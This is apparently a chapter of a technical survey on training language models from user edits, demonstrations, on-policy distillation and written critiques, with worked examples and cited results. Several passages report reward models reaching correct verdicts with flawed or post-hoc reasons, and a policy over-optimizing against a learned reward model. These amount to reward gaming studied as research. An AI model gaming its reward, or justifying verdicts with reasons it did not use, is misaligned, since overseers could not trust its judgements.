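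About a quarter of the benchmark came from the same collection as the training data. In every training pair, the better version was the one a person had edited, so the reward model could have learned to recognise human editing instead of good writing. But nine experienced writers also judged revisions made by a language model, and they agreed with the reward model 66% of the time. Agreement rose to 72.2% when the scores differed by more than one point on a ten-point scale. This suggests that the reward model had learned something about quality, though not enough to replace the writers.

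An edit usually comes without a stated reason. Chakrabarty and colleagues had not collected the editors' reasons, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write plausible ones, guided by five examples from two professional writers. The editors' actual reasons may have been different.

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) presents CIPHER, a method for inferring a user's taste over time. For each substantial edit, a language model describes the preference that best explains it, such as "bullet points, brief", and CIPHER stores the description with the document. For a new document, it finds the most similar earlier ones, combines their descriptions and adds the result to the prompt. The policy does not change, and the user can read and correct the description. In tests on summaries and emails, with GPT-4 playing the user, CIPHER's output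 needed less editing than that of the methods it was compared with.

One edit may be consistent with several preferences. A user who cuts a paragraph to three bullet points may want bullet points, brevity or both. The same user may want something else in another setting, and *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) notes that recognising the setting is a separate problem from inferring the preference.

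An edit also doesn't show how much it improved the response. Adding the word "not" to a piece of medical advice may matter more than rewriting every sentence in a friendlier tone, but it changes far less text. Chakrabarty and colleagues could train on the size of an improvement as well as on preferences because their collection includes a quality score for each version. CH-Wang and colleagues lacked such scores for their repairs, and they warn that intermediate versions, with only some of the edits made, may be worse than the original because their parts no longer fit together. For example, if someone corrects only the first line of the pens answer to 17 × 6 = 102, the next line still reads 112 − 30 = 82.

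Finally, the editor may have stopped once the response was good enough. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on edits by a simulated user, another language model with hidden style preferences. A thorough editor applied all of these preferences each time, while a partial editor applied only a random subset. They then had the thorough editor revise the trained policies' responses. The table shows the average amount of editing as a fraction of the response's length.

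| Training | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO plus imitation | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained policies during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

For summaries, imitating the partial editor gave almost no benefit, since the policy learned to produce half-finished work. This agrees with the paper's theory, in which the error left by imitation depends on how often an edit reaches the best response. DPO avoids this limit, at least in theory, because it needs only the direction of improvement. But on summaries, DPO trained on the thorough editor's edits did worse than no training.

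Adding imitation to DPO greatly improved summaries, as one would expect if likelihood displacement was part of the problem, though Misra and colleagues did not measure displacement. They noticed that policies trained with DPO, with or without imitation, tended to repeat text up to the length limit, and they trimmed the repetitions before scoring.

No training loss was best in every column. The method in the last row tries all three policies and increasingly uses the one whose responses need the least editing. It was never the best, but it was within 0.09 of the best in every column.

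Outside such simulations, measuring edits can overrate a response, because one that the user leaves alone counts as needing no edits even if the user was in a hurry or did not notice a mistake.

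## Demonstrations and token-by-token teachers

A demonstration is a complete response produced by the teacher, whereas an edit may only partly fix the learner's response. The learner doesn't have to make an attempt first or search for a better one afterwards. But a policy that learns only from demonstrations can fail in situations its teacher never encountered.

### A target for every token

To imitate a demonstration, a policy practises on it one token at a time. It receives the prompt and the demonstration so far, and training makes the teacher's next token more likely. If y* is the demonstration, the loss is

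loss = −Σₜ log π(y*ₜ | prompt, y*₁, …, y*ₜ₋₁)

In the pens demonstration, the target after "12 × 6 =" is 72, and the target after "72 ÷ 8 =" is 9. Imitation supplies the 9 even to a policy that would never have written it, which a score cannot do. Every token also has its own target, so there is no score to divide among the tokens.

But the demonstration only shows what to write after correct text. It doesn't contain the line 17 × 6 = 112, so it can't show what to write after it. A policy that makes this mistake has to continue from text unlike anything it trained on.

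### How errors compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how much damage this can do. Suppose a policy takes T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and differs from the expert with probability ε in the situations that the expert gets into. If J is the expected total cost, π the policy and π* the expert, then

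J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

T is squared because the learner has about an ε chance of making its first mistake at each of the T steps, and that mistake can spoil up to T remaining steps. The bound is tight, since imitation does this badly on some tasks.

A policy with a low error rate in the situations that it gets into itself has a better guarantee:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

Here ε is the error rate in those situations, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. With u = 1 and one error in 10,000 steps, the linear bound allows an extra cost of 0.1 over 1,000 steps and 1 over 10,000 steps. The quadratic bound allows 100 over 1,000 steps and 10,000 over 10,000 steps, which is equivalent to failing at every step.

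The size of u depends on whether the expert can repair the mistake. An expert who takes over after the error 17 × 6 = 112 can correct the product to 102, but one who takes over a chess game after the loss of a queen may still lose. At worst, u is as large as T, and the second bound is no better than the first.

Language models usually do much better than the quadratic bound. In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), imitating solutions to 400,000 prompts brought a model with 8 billion parameters to 60% on the 2024 AIME. But the company estimated that reaching 70% this way would take about 2 million prompts.

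### Asking the teacher about the learner's mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a policy to imitate the expert's own runs.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of these situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything collected so far, and repeat from step 2.

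If the policy writes 17 × 6 = 112, the expert has to supply the next words, perhaps "That should be 102." The policy's output determines the text the expert has to continue, but the expert's continuation doesn't depend on what the policy would have written next, so the feedback is still instructive.

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies meets the linear bound, up to a constant. Here ε is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected, so DAgger can't help if no policy of the chosen kind can imitate the expert in those situations. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on handwriting recognition and two games, Super Mario Bros. and a racing game, and it did better than earlier methods on both games.

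This method takes a lot of the expert's time. For Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program, which could be queried any number of times. But a person teaching a language model this way would have to read thousands of unfinished, often confused responses and continue each one.

### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Demonstrations can also serve as evidence of what the teacher wants. Inverse reinforcement learning, a problem Ng and Russell set out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), infers a reward that would explain the demonstrated behaviour. That reward can then score responses that no teacher demonstrated. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes recent work that trains language reward models from demonstrations instead of preferences.

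But many rewards fit the same behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons. A reward that is the same for every action makes all behaviour optimal, including the teacher's. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best. And the teacher's behaviour may fit two different aims equally well. The pens demonstration is correct, is short and counts in whole boxes, so a reward for any of these traits would explain it, just as "correct", "longer" and "politer" each explained the same preference.

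Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out that this ambiguity remains even with perfect information about the best behaviour. They show that demonstrations of the same reward in sufficiently different environments can help resolve it. For example, if the teacher counts single pens in a problem where the pens used don't fill whole boxes, the learner can rule out whole boxes as the aim.

Training a policy often doesn't require knowing which candidate reward is the true one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a reward is good enough for this purpose if it has the same optimal policies as the true reward. But two rewards that have the same optimal policies on one problem may have different ones on another.

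The inference also needs an assumption about how the teacher's behaviour relates to the teacher's aims. A common one is Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value, so better actions are more likely but not certain. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that the standard assumptions all treat people as roughly optimal apart from noise, which is usually wrong. If a teacher always makes the same mistake, the algorithm may infer that the teacher prefers the mistaken action.

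Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that ordinary imitation is already a special case of inverse reinforcement learning. In their analysis, the log-probability that a trained policy gives a token equals a reward for that token plus the change in the value of the text:

log π(aₜ | sₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The value terms cancel along a response, except at the ends, so using the log-probability as the reward leaves the best policy unchanged. But log-probabilities are never positive, so adding them up favours short responses. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability that a copy of the policy saved halfway through training assigns to the same token. A token gets a high reward if the second half of training made it more likely.

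They illustrate this with a problem about overtime pay at 1.2 times the normal rate. They changed 1.2 to 2.2 in a correct solution, which raised the answer from 460 to 510. The wrong digit got a low reward, while the rewards for most other tokens hardly changed. This is only one example, and they planted the error themselves. However, training on these token rewards improved on plain imitation for four models, without new demonstrations.

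### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation, like DAgger, asks a teacher about the learner's own text, but the teacher is another language model. Thinking Machines Lab describes four steps:

1. The policy writes a response.
2. The teacher model reads the response and computes the probability it would have given to each token, based on the prompt and the policy's text up to that point.
3. Each token gets the advantage Aₜ = log π_T(aₜ | sₜ) − log π(aₜ | sₜ), where π_T is the teacher and π the policy.
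4. A policy-gradient update uses these advantages to change the policy.

The teacher only has to read the response, which is much cheaper than writing one. Here is how the method might treat the faulty answer to the pens problem, with invented probabilities and each number as one token:

| Text so far | Policy writes | Policy's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
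| 17 × 6 = | 112 | 0.90 | 0.01 | −4.50 |
| 112 − 30 = | 82 | 0.95 | 0.98 | +0.03 |
| 82 ÷ 8 = | 10.25 | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |

GRPO gave all three numbers −0.6, but the token-by-token teacher puts nearly the whole penalty on the multiplication. It assigns high probability to 82 and 10.25 because they follow from the text before them, even though 10.25 is the wrong answer.

Thinking Machines Lab published a real example of the same pattern. The question was about ice cubes in a frying pan, and the right answer is 0, because they melt. A small Qwen3 model treated it as pure arithmetic. When a much larger model graded the response, it gave the heaviest penalties to tokens that began the phrases that led the small model to its mistake. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because the preceding text made that answer entirely predictable.

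This is credit assignment, since the method turns a judgement of the response into different updates for different tokens. It needs no reward model or final score. Each token's advantage ignores everything the policy writes after it. According to *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), this biases the update if the goal is to match the teacher on whole responses, but it also makes the update much less noisy. In the worst case, the variance grows with the square of the response length, compared with the fourth power when each advantage includes later tokens.

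### KL divergence

The quantity behind these advantages is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) log[ p(v) / q(v) ]

The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Their order matters because the average is over tokens drawn from the first distribution, p. Reverse KL puts the policy first and the teacher second. On average, the advantage above is minus the reverse KL, so the updates push the reverse KL towards zero. Forward KL puts the teacher first, and imitating text sampled from the teacher reduces it.

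The two can lead to quite different updates. The next table uses the multiplication example again, with the policy's probabilities from the discussion of marks. Its last two columns show the average change in each token's logit, before scaling by the learning rate.

| Token after "17 × 6 =" | Policy | Teacher | Log-ratio | Change, reverse KL | Change, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 0.90 | 0.01 | −4.50 | −0.33 | −0.89 |
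| 122 | 0.08 | 0.01 | −2.08 | +0.16 | −0.07 |
| 102 | 0.02 | 0.98 | +3.89 | +0.16 | +0.96 |

Reverse KL is 4.14 here and forward KL is 3.75. Both updates make 112 less likely, but the reverse KL update raises the wrong answer 122 as much as the right answer 102, because the policy rarely writes 102 and so the teacher rarely scores it.

In its usual form, on-policy distillation gives evaluative feedback. The teacher model assigns a probability to every possible next token, but the algorithm uses only the probability of the token that the policy wrote. Versions that use the teacher's probabilities for many tokens at each position give more instructive feedback.

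### How well it works

The best-known results are in the Qwen3 Technical Report, and Thinking Machines Lab cites them. Both methods in the table started from a model already trained to imitate a teacher's solutions.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 55.0% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

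Distillation did better with a tenth of the computing time. But the 1,800 hours don't include training the teacher, and the method needs a teacher that is already better than the policy at the task.

In its own experiments, Thinking Machines Lab raised its model from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps. In a more controlled comparison, it trained a model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result to teach the original model, which caught up in fewer than 10 steps. Feedback on every token probably explains part of this speed, but the search for a strategy had already happened during reinforcement learning. The company itself says that distillation only has to copy the final strategy.

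### Agreement and responsibility

A teacher can disagree with a token that did no harm. Suppose the teacher usually solves the pens problem by counting boxes and starts with "17 × 6" only 10% of the time, while the policy does so 90% of the time. Starting this way gets an advantage of −2.20, even if the policy then multiplies correctly and reaches 9. A teacher can also miss a real mistake. If it is about as likely as the policy to write 112, that mistake gets an advantage of about zero.

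Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, measured how often the two come apart. They used two small Qwen3 models as students. At points where a response could branch, they estimated each next token's chance of leading to a correct answer from many continuations, much as VinePPO does for reasoning steps. The average reward-based change to a token's logit is then

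P(token) × (chance of success after the token − average chance of success)

The change under distillation has the same form, with the log-ratio in place of the chance of success, so the researchers could compare the directions of the two updates on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical).

On a set of reading questions, the average agreement between the updates was only 0.03, with a standard deviation of about 0.9, so the teachers often pushed strongly towards success and nearly as often away from it. Some disagreements were only about style, such as "four" against "4", and the size of a disagreement barely predicted whether it was useful. For the larger student, agreement averaged 0.058 on responses that ended in a wrong answer and 0.001 on correct ones. When the researchers gave more weight to choices that affected the outcome, the averages for wrong responses rose to around 0.1. So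 the teacher's signal is more useful on failures, but it is still a noisy guide to which token caused them.

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, tested a token's responsibility for the outcome more directly by replacing tokens. In ten mathematics problems that the teacher always solved and the student always failed, they changed one token of a failed solution to the teacher's choice and let the student finish. The student succeeded 11.3% of the time, compared with 9.9% when it tried again from the same point without the teacher's token. Letting the teacher write 128 tokens raised success by 16.5 percentage points. A single token rarely decided the outcome in these longer solutions, unlike in the pens problem, where one number does.

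Repeated replacements helped much more. On 200 randomly chosen problems, the student alone was right 28.4% of the time and the teacher 76.9%. Replacing about 408 tokens per solution, always at points where the two models preferred different tokens, raised the student's accuracy to 74.5%. With about 25 replacements per solution, picking the largest disagreements beat picking at random by 15 to 18 percentage points. Li and colleagues also found that their measures could hardly predict whether any one replacement would help, but a weak tendency can add up over many replacements. This may explain why their result seems to conflict with Armandpour and colleagues' finding that the size of a disagreement is a poor guide.

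*Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in training. Training depends most on moving in the right direction on a small group of tokens with large disagreements, and less on the size of the update.

Agreement with the teacher is also a poor measure of progress. Li and colleagues found that it generally rose steadily during training, while the students' accuracy fluctuated and sometimes fell. They suspect that training taught the students some useful corrections but disturbed their choices elsewhere.

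Distillation copies whatever distinguishes the teacher, including traits unrelated to correctness, and developers can use this to shorten a student's responses. In LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles*, the teacher had learned to solve mathematics problems in about 6,200 tokens, while the student used about 18,700. Distillation without a reward for correct answers cut the student's responses to mostly 5,500 to 6,700 tokens, and its score rose from 0.846 to 0.895.

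### When the policy can't follow the teacher

Students don't always learn more from a better teacher. In *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained seven teacher-student pairs for 200 updates each. Two of the teachers were versions of the student after further reinforcement learning, and their students closed 71% and 77% of the accuracy gap between student and teacher. Students with larger models as teachers closed only 13% to 47.5% of the gap, and training stalled while the two models still disagreed a good deal. The researchers don't know why. One of the larger teachers still produced the biggest gain, 22.8 percentage points, because its student started so far behind.

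One likely cause is the problem with 102 in the table above. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, show that if a token has almost no probability under the policy, training changes that probability very little, however strongly the teacher prefers the token. Training can therefore suppress the policy's usual output without teaching the replacement. For example, in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), a student trained with reverse KL followed the teacher's step-by-step method for looking up numbers but got most of the numbers wrong, such as writing 0135 instead of 8135. Training with forward KL taught it the right numbers.

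The most dramatic failure Zhang and colleagues studied occurred because their student and teacher used different tokens to end a response. Training made the student's end token less likely, but the student never learned to use the teacher's, so its responses grew longer and became repetitive. Its agreement with the teacher stayed high throughout because the teacher also tends to repeat itself when continuing repetitive text. Fu and colleagues saw the same thing in their experiments. A teacher's probabilities are thus least reliable on text it would never have written, and compounding errors lead the student to produce such text. DAgger's guarantee, however, relies on an expert who can recover from such situations.

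Even a correct advantage may not have its intended effect, because all the tokens share the network's parameters. When Zhang and colleagues updated a model on one token, that token's probability nearly always moved in the direction of its advantage. In ordinary training on many tokens at once, this happened only about half the time.

Some repairs are simple. Giving both models the same end token, or leaving that token out of training, prevented the collapse. Fu and colleagues tested a similar exclusion of special tokens on mathematics, and it raised the average score from 36.4 to 40.7. Without the exclusion, comparing the models over the teacher's most likely tokens, instead of only the token the policy wrote, gave an average of 41.7. Zhang and colleagues use forward KL only where the policy gives too little probability to the teacher's preferred tokens. This improved average accuracy by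 1.4 to 2.5 points in mathematics and 2.9 to 3.4 in programming, and made each training step at most 7% slower.

Researchers disagree about whether imitating the teacher first also helps. Zhang and colleagues recommend it because it makes the teacher's tokens likely enough for the policy to write them. Zhao and colleagues tried it with two pairs of models and found no benefit. Final accuracy was 40.2% with imitation and 42.7% without it for one pair, and 22.6% with it and 22.7% without it for the other.

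## Written critiques used to train reward models

In the pens problem, "correct", "longer" and "politer" explained a single preference equally well, and we needed more pairs to tell them apart. A person could identify the right explanation by adding a reason, such as "I chose it because the multiplication is right". But the Bradley-Terry loss takes only two responses and a choice, so it can't use the reason. To learn from a written reason, a reward model needs a different kind of input or output.

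### Phrases as changes in features

Yang and colleagues found a fairly direct way to do this for robot arms in 2024. They first trained a network to connect phrases with changes in behaviour. Each training example had two trajectories, A and B, and a phrase describing how B differed from A, such as "move closer to the cube". The phrase didn't have to describe an improvement. The network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, φ, and each phrase into another, ψ, and the training loss is

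loss = −log σ( ψ · (φ_B − φ_A) )

The loss is small if the phrase points in the same direction as the change from A to B. On new examples, the direction was right about 85% of the time in one simulation and 83% in another.

After this preparation, a user watches one trajectory and comments on it, for example "move farther from the stove". Adding the phrase's numbers to the trajectory's gives an imaginary improved trajectory, φ + ψ, and the reward model learns to prefer this to the original, using the Bradley-Terry loss. The user could have commented on speed or height but chose the stove, so a second term in the loss trains the reward model to prefer the requested change over other possible changes.

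The simple reward model with three features shows why this helps. Suppose the comment "get the arithmetic right" adds 1 to correctness and nothing to length or politeness, and that the only other possible comments ask for a longer or a politer answer. If all three weights start at zero, the first update changes them as follows, before scaling by the learning rate:

| Feedback | Correctness | Length | Politeness |
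|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Comment, first term only | +0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Comment, both terms | +1.00 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

One comment is enough to assign the credit to correctness. The second term overcorrects a little, because it teaches the model that the user dislikes length and politeness when the user may not care about either.

Yang and colleagues tested the method with ten people and a real robot arm, which had to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. Each person taught it once with 20 comments and once with 20 comparisons. In a survey afterwards, they scored the comment method 23.9% higher on average. Each comment, including typing, also took 11.3% less time than a comparison, since people watched one trajectory instead of two. Nine of the ten were satisfied with the time comments took, compared with one for comparisons. But more people found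 comparisons convenient (eight) than comments (six).

The study was small, and the 23.9% measures people's opinions of the method, not how well the robot did the task. People also rated the learned behaviour higher over the whole session, although their ratings dipped between the fifth and tenth comments. The method's main limitation is its vocabulary. The researchers had to collect 321 trajectories and about 500 sentences for this one task, and the system can't make much use of comments about objects missing from that data.

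### Criteria in a prompt

A language model can already interpret criteria such as "get the arithmetic right", so developers can put them in its prompt and ask it to judge responses. A list of criteria with instructions for applying them is called a rubric. The Open Rubric System of Jia and colleagues uses this approach, generating new criteria for each pair of responses.

The system follows general guidelines on how to write criteria, and its accuracy depends a good deal on their wording. The researchers improved the guidelines by having another model propose edits and keeping those that agreed best with about 2,000 human preferences. This raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, from 85.4% to 90.7%. Accuracy was 86.2% when the model wrote its criteria from the question alone, before seeing the responses. It makes sense that seeing the responses helps, because a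 reason for preferring one has to concern a difference between them.

A policy trained with the system averaged 71.3 on five tests, compared with 68.4 for one trained with an ordinary reward model. Nearly three quarters of that gain came from one test. The judge had 235 billion parameters, so a smaller one may not do as well. People supplied preferences and helped write the guidelines, but the model generated the reasons for each verdict.

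### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A generative reward model writes a critique of two responses and then gives a verdict. This lets it work through a step such as a multiplication in words before deciding, which an ordinary reward model can't do. Developers usually train it with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't.

The credit assignment problem comes up a third time here, because one reward now covers a whole critique. In the pens problem, a critique that prefers the answer 9 because it is "friendlier and more detailed" gets the same reward as one that checks the multiplication. A critique with poor reasoning can often get this reward, because a random guess between two verdicts is right half the time.

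Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often models reach correct verdicts with flawed critiques. They used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explained their preferences, and counted a critique as flawed if its main arguments didn't match the person's well enough. Critiques were flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44% of those from a reward model with 7 billion parameters.

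A mismatch doesn't prove that a reason is bad, since people can prefer the same response for different good reasons. But *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear case. A user wanted advertisements with a limit of 100, which the human expert took to mean characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the same response as the expert. The larger model, o3, identified that the rejected response broke the limit. The smaller one credited the chosen response for its emoji and its heading, "Under 100 Characters", without checking whether the heading was true.

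Training a reward model on labels alone seems to make the reasons it gives worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues measured what share of a person's reasons also appeared in the model's list. During this training, that share fell from 25% to 21%, and from 24% to 17% on creative writing. The proportion of the model's reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%, so the model was learning to pick the better response without identifying the differences that made it better.

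A reward model that gives mismatched reasons for correct verdicts can seriously damage a policy trained against it. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative reward models that agreed with human labels on HelpSteer3 about equally often, 74.1% and 74.7% of the time. The first gave mismatched reasons for 40% of its correct verdicts and the second for 59%. When the researchers trained the same policy with each model, the reward rose steadily both times. On outside tests, however, the policy trained with the first model kept improving, while the one trained with the second got much worse.

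### Rewarding the reasons as well

An obvious remedy is to reward the critique too. Lai and colleagues gave a reward only if the verdict was right and another model judged that the critique captured the main reasons in a reference critique. They tried this with Qwen3-14B as the reward model, then used each version to train a smaller policy, which averaged 53.9 on eight tests before training.

| Reward model | Correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 | Correct verdicts with mismatched reasons | Trained policy's average score |
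|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Trained on labels | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| Trained on labels and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

Across the reward models compared, the policy's score had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of verdicts that were right for matching reasons, but only 0.37 with the share that were right for any reason. The comparison included only a few reward models, and some had trained on the first measure, so the exact figures don't mean much. The reference critiques were also only partly human, since Gemini 3 Pro combined people's comments where these existed and otherwise wrote a reason to fit the label.

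Wang, Liu and colleagues multiplied the reward for the verdict by a score for the reasons, which was higher if the model listed a person's reasons near the top. This raised average accuracy on two benchmarks from 80.3% to 84.6% for their larger model. When they rewarded the reasons alone, the model gave verdicts that contradicted its own critiques. So a reward model can learn to write the reasons a person would give without basing its verdict on them. Even when the verdict is right and the reasons match a person's, the model may have picked the winner first and then written the expected explanation.

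Few preference datasets include human reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that rewarding reasons where human ones were available, and only verdicts elsewhere, worked worse than ignoring the reasons. They got better results by training another model to predict how well a critique would match a person's, and using its predictions for the remaining pairs. This raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%.

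A later comparison found less benefit. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, trained two models on 60,000 preference pairs, 12,000 of which had human critiques. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Labels only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Matching human reasons (Wang, Liu and colleagues) | 65.9% | 66.6% |
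| Predicted match with human reasons (Wang, Wang and colleagues) | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Imitating the critiques was worse than using labels, and the two earlier methods for rewarding reasons made almost no difference. However, the second and fourth rows used only the 12,000 pairs with critiques, so the method in the fourth row did about as well as labels while using a fifth of the data. The fifth row, which used all the pairs, is the fairest test of adding reasons to labels, and it shows no clear gain. But the developers of a competing method ran these tests, and they may not have got the best possible results from the older methods.

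EnGRICH itself uses the human critiques to train a model that lists the key points a good critique of a given pair should cover. A second model checks a critique against the list. If the critique gets m points right, leaves out u and gets e wrong, its score is

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Suppose the key points for the pens problem are that 17 × 6 is 102, that the later steps follow correctly from the mistake, and that the answer should be 9. A critique that includes the first point, omits the second and gives 8 as the right answer scores 2 / (2 + 1 + 2) = 0.4. This score adds to the reward only if the verdict is right. If every verdict in a group is wrong, GRPO gets no training signal, so the reward model revises one of the critiques. For this revision, it is shown which points the critique missed or got wrong, but not which response people preferred.

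Li, Wang and colleagues tested two restricted versions of EnGRICH with Gemma3-12B, and neither beat training on labels, which gave an average accuracy of 67.4%. When they froze the model that lists key points after it had learned from the human critiques, accuracy fell to 66.7%. When they used key points only for the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, it was 67.4%. So the critiques helped only when the lists kept improving during training and also covered the other 48,000 pairs.

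### Learning from an expert's critiques

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, compared critiques with scores more directly. They wanted to know how few expert judgements are needed to train a policy on work that can't be graded automatically. They used stronger language models in place of human experts. In one task, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words and Claude Opus 4.1 judged them. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for the first experiment in an AI safety research project and Claude Opus 4.5 judged those. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each piece, then scored it out of 100.

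To find out how much improvement was possible, the researchers first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 of them. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then measured every cheaper method by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (score after the method − starting score) / (score after direct training − starting score)

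A method that raised the story score by 31 points would therefore have a PGR of about 80%.

The methods that needed fewer expert judgements than direct training trained the policy against a reward model built from the same model as the policy. In each round, the policy trained for a while, the expert criticised some of its latest work, and the researchers updated the reward model. The table shows the best results for each approach and how many times fewer expert judgements it needed than direct training.

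| Reward model | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Plans (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Given the expert's instructions, with no critiques | 8% | 39% |
| Given rubrics or examples based on critiques | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | up to 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on critiques and scores, less data | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on critiques and scores, more data | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

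For the rubrics, a strong model compared ten of the expert's gradings with the reward model's and wrote instructions to bring the two closer. The researchers generated up to 20 of these prompts and used the three that produced gradings closest to the expert's. This helped in the first round, but hardly at all after that. Haiku did no better with rubrics than with the plain instructions. Jia and colleagues had more success with rubrics, but their judge was a far larger model. Ye and Benton also tried using critiques to rewrite the policy's prompt, which bypasses the reward model. This recovered none of the gap for stories and 25% of it for plans.

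Fine-tuning the reward model to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores worked much better. In the smallest version for stories, training started with 3,000 examples and added 1,500 per round. Fresh critiques were important. When Ye and Benton restarted the story policy from scratch, reward models from the second and third rounds could recover the whole gap, but the first-round model, trained only on critiques of the untrained policy's stories, could not.

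They then tested critiques and scores separately, again using the stories. One reward model was trained to predict the expert's score directly, without critiques. It started with 20,000 expert scores, but the policy still over-optimized against it within 200 steps in every round. Another was trained on critiques without scores. It was given each critique, generated its own grading of the story, and then learned to produce such gradings without the critique. Starting with only 3,000 critiques, it recovered about 80% of the gap, the same as a version that was also given the scores.

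Once the reward model had the critiques, the scores added nothing measurable. The failure of the model trained on scores is a little harder to interpret, because it produced a number immediately while the others wrote out their reasoning first. Some of their robustness may have come from the writing. A fairer comparison would include a reward model that writes its own critique but learns only from the expert's score. Ye and Benton didn't test such a model, but the results of Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that its reasons would get worse during training.

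Their results also depend on how well a language model can stand in for a human expert. Its judgements may be easier to imitate than a person's, particularly for Haiku, which comes from the same company as the expert, Opus. Opus also graded the final work, so a PGR of 100% means that it scored the result as highly as the output of a policy trained directly on its scores. Human readers might not agree.

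The study covers only two tasks, with one or two runs per method, and results varied noticeably between runs on the same data. That variation is too small to explain the difference between 8% and 80%, but Haiku's 35% and 39% are effectively the same.

Even the methods that need less data require thousands of critiques. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a small number of critiques made it agree with the expert less than it had with instructions alone, and it took several thousand to reverse this. For the stories, a method that needs twenty times fewer judgements than direct training still needs roughly 7,500. If each critique took a person 20 minutes, that would take 2,500 hours.

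## Written critiques used to train the policy

A critique can also train the policy directly, without a reward model. A language model may respond better with a critique in its prompt than with the question alone. The methods in this section try to train the policy to keep that improvement when the critique is removed. Some have the policy write a new response, and others have it reassess the original one.

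### Rewriting a response and imitating the result

The older approach has three steps:

1. The policy writes a response, and a person criticises it.
2. A model reads the question, the response and the critique, and writes several new versions.
3. The version that best follows the critique becomes a training target, which the policy learns to produce from the question alone.

In the pens problem, the critique supplies only the 102, so the model has to work out 72 and 9 itself. The policy then imitates the whole new solution. Although the critique located the mistake, the training loss doesn't use that location and treats the new solution like any other demonstration.

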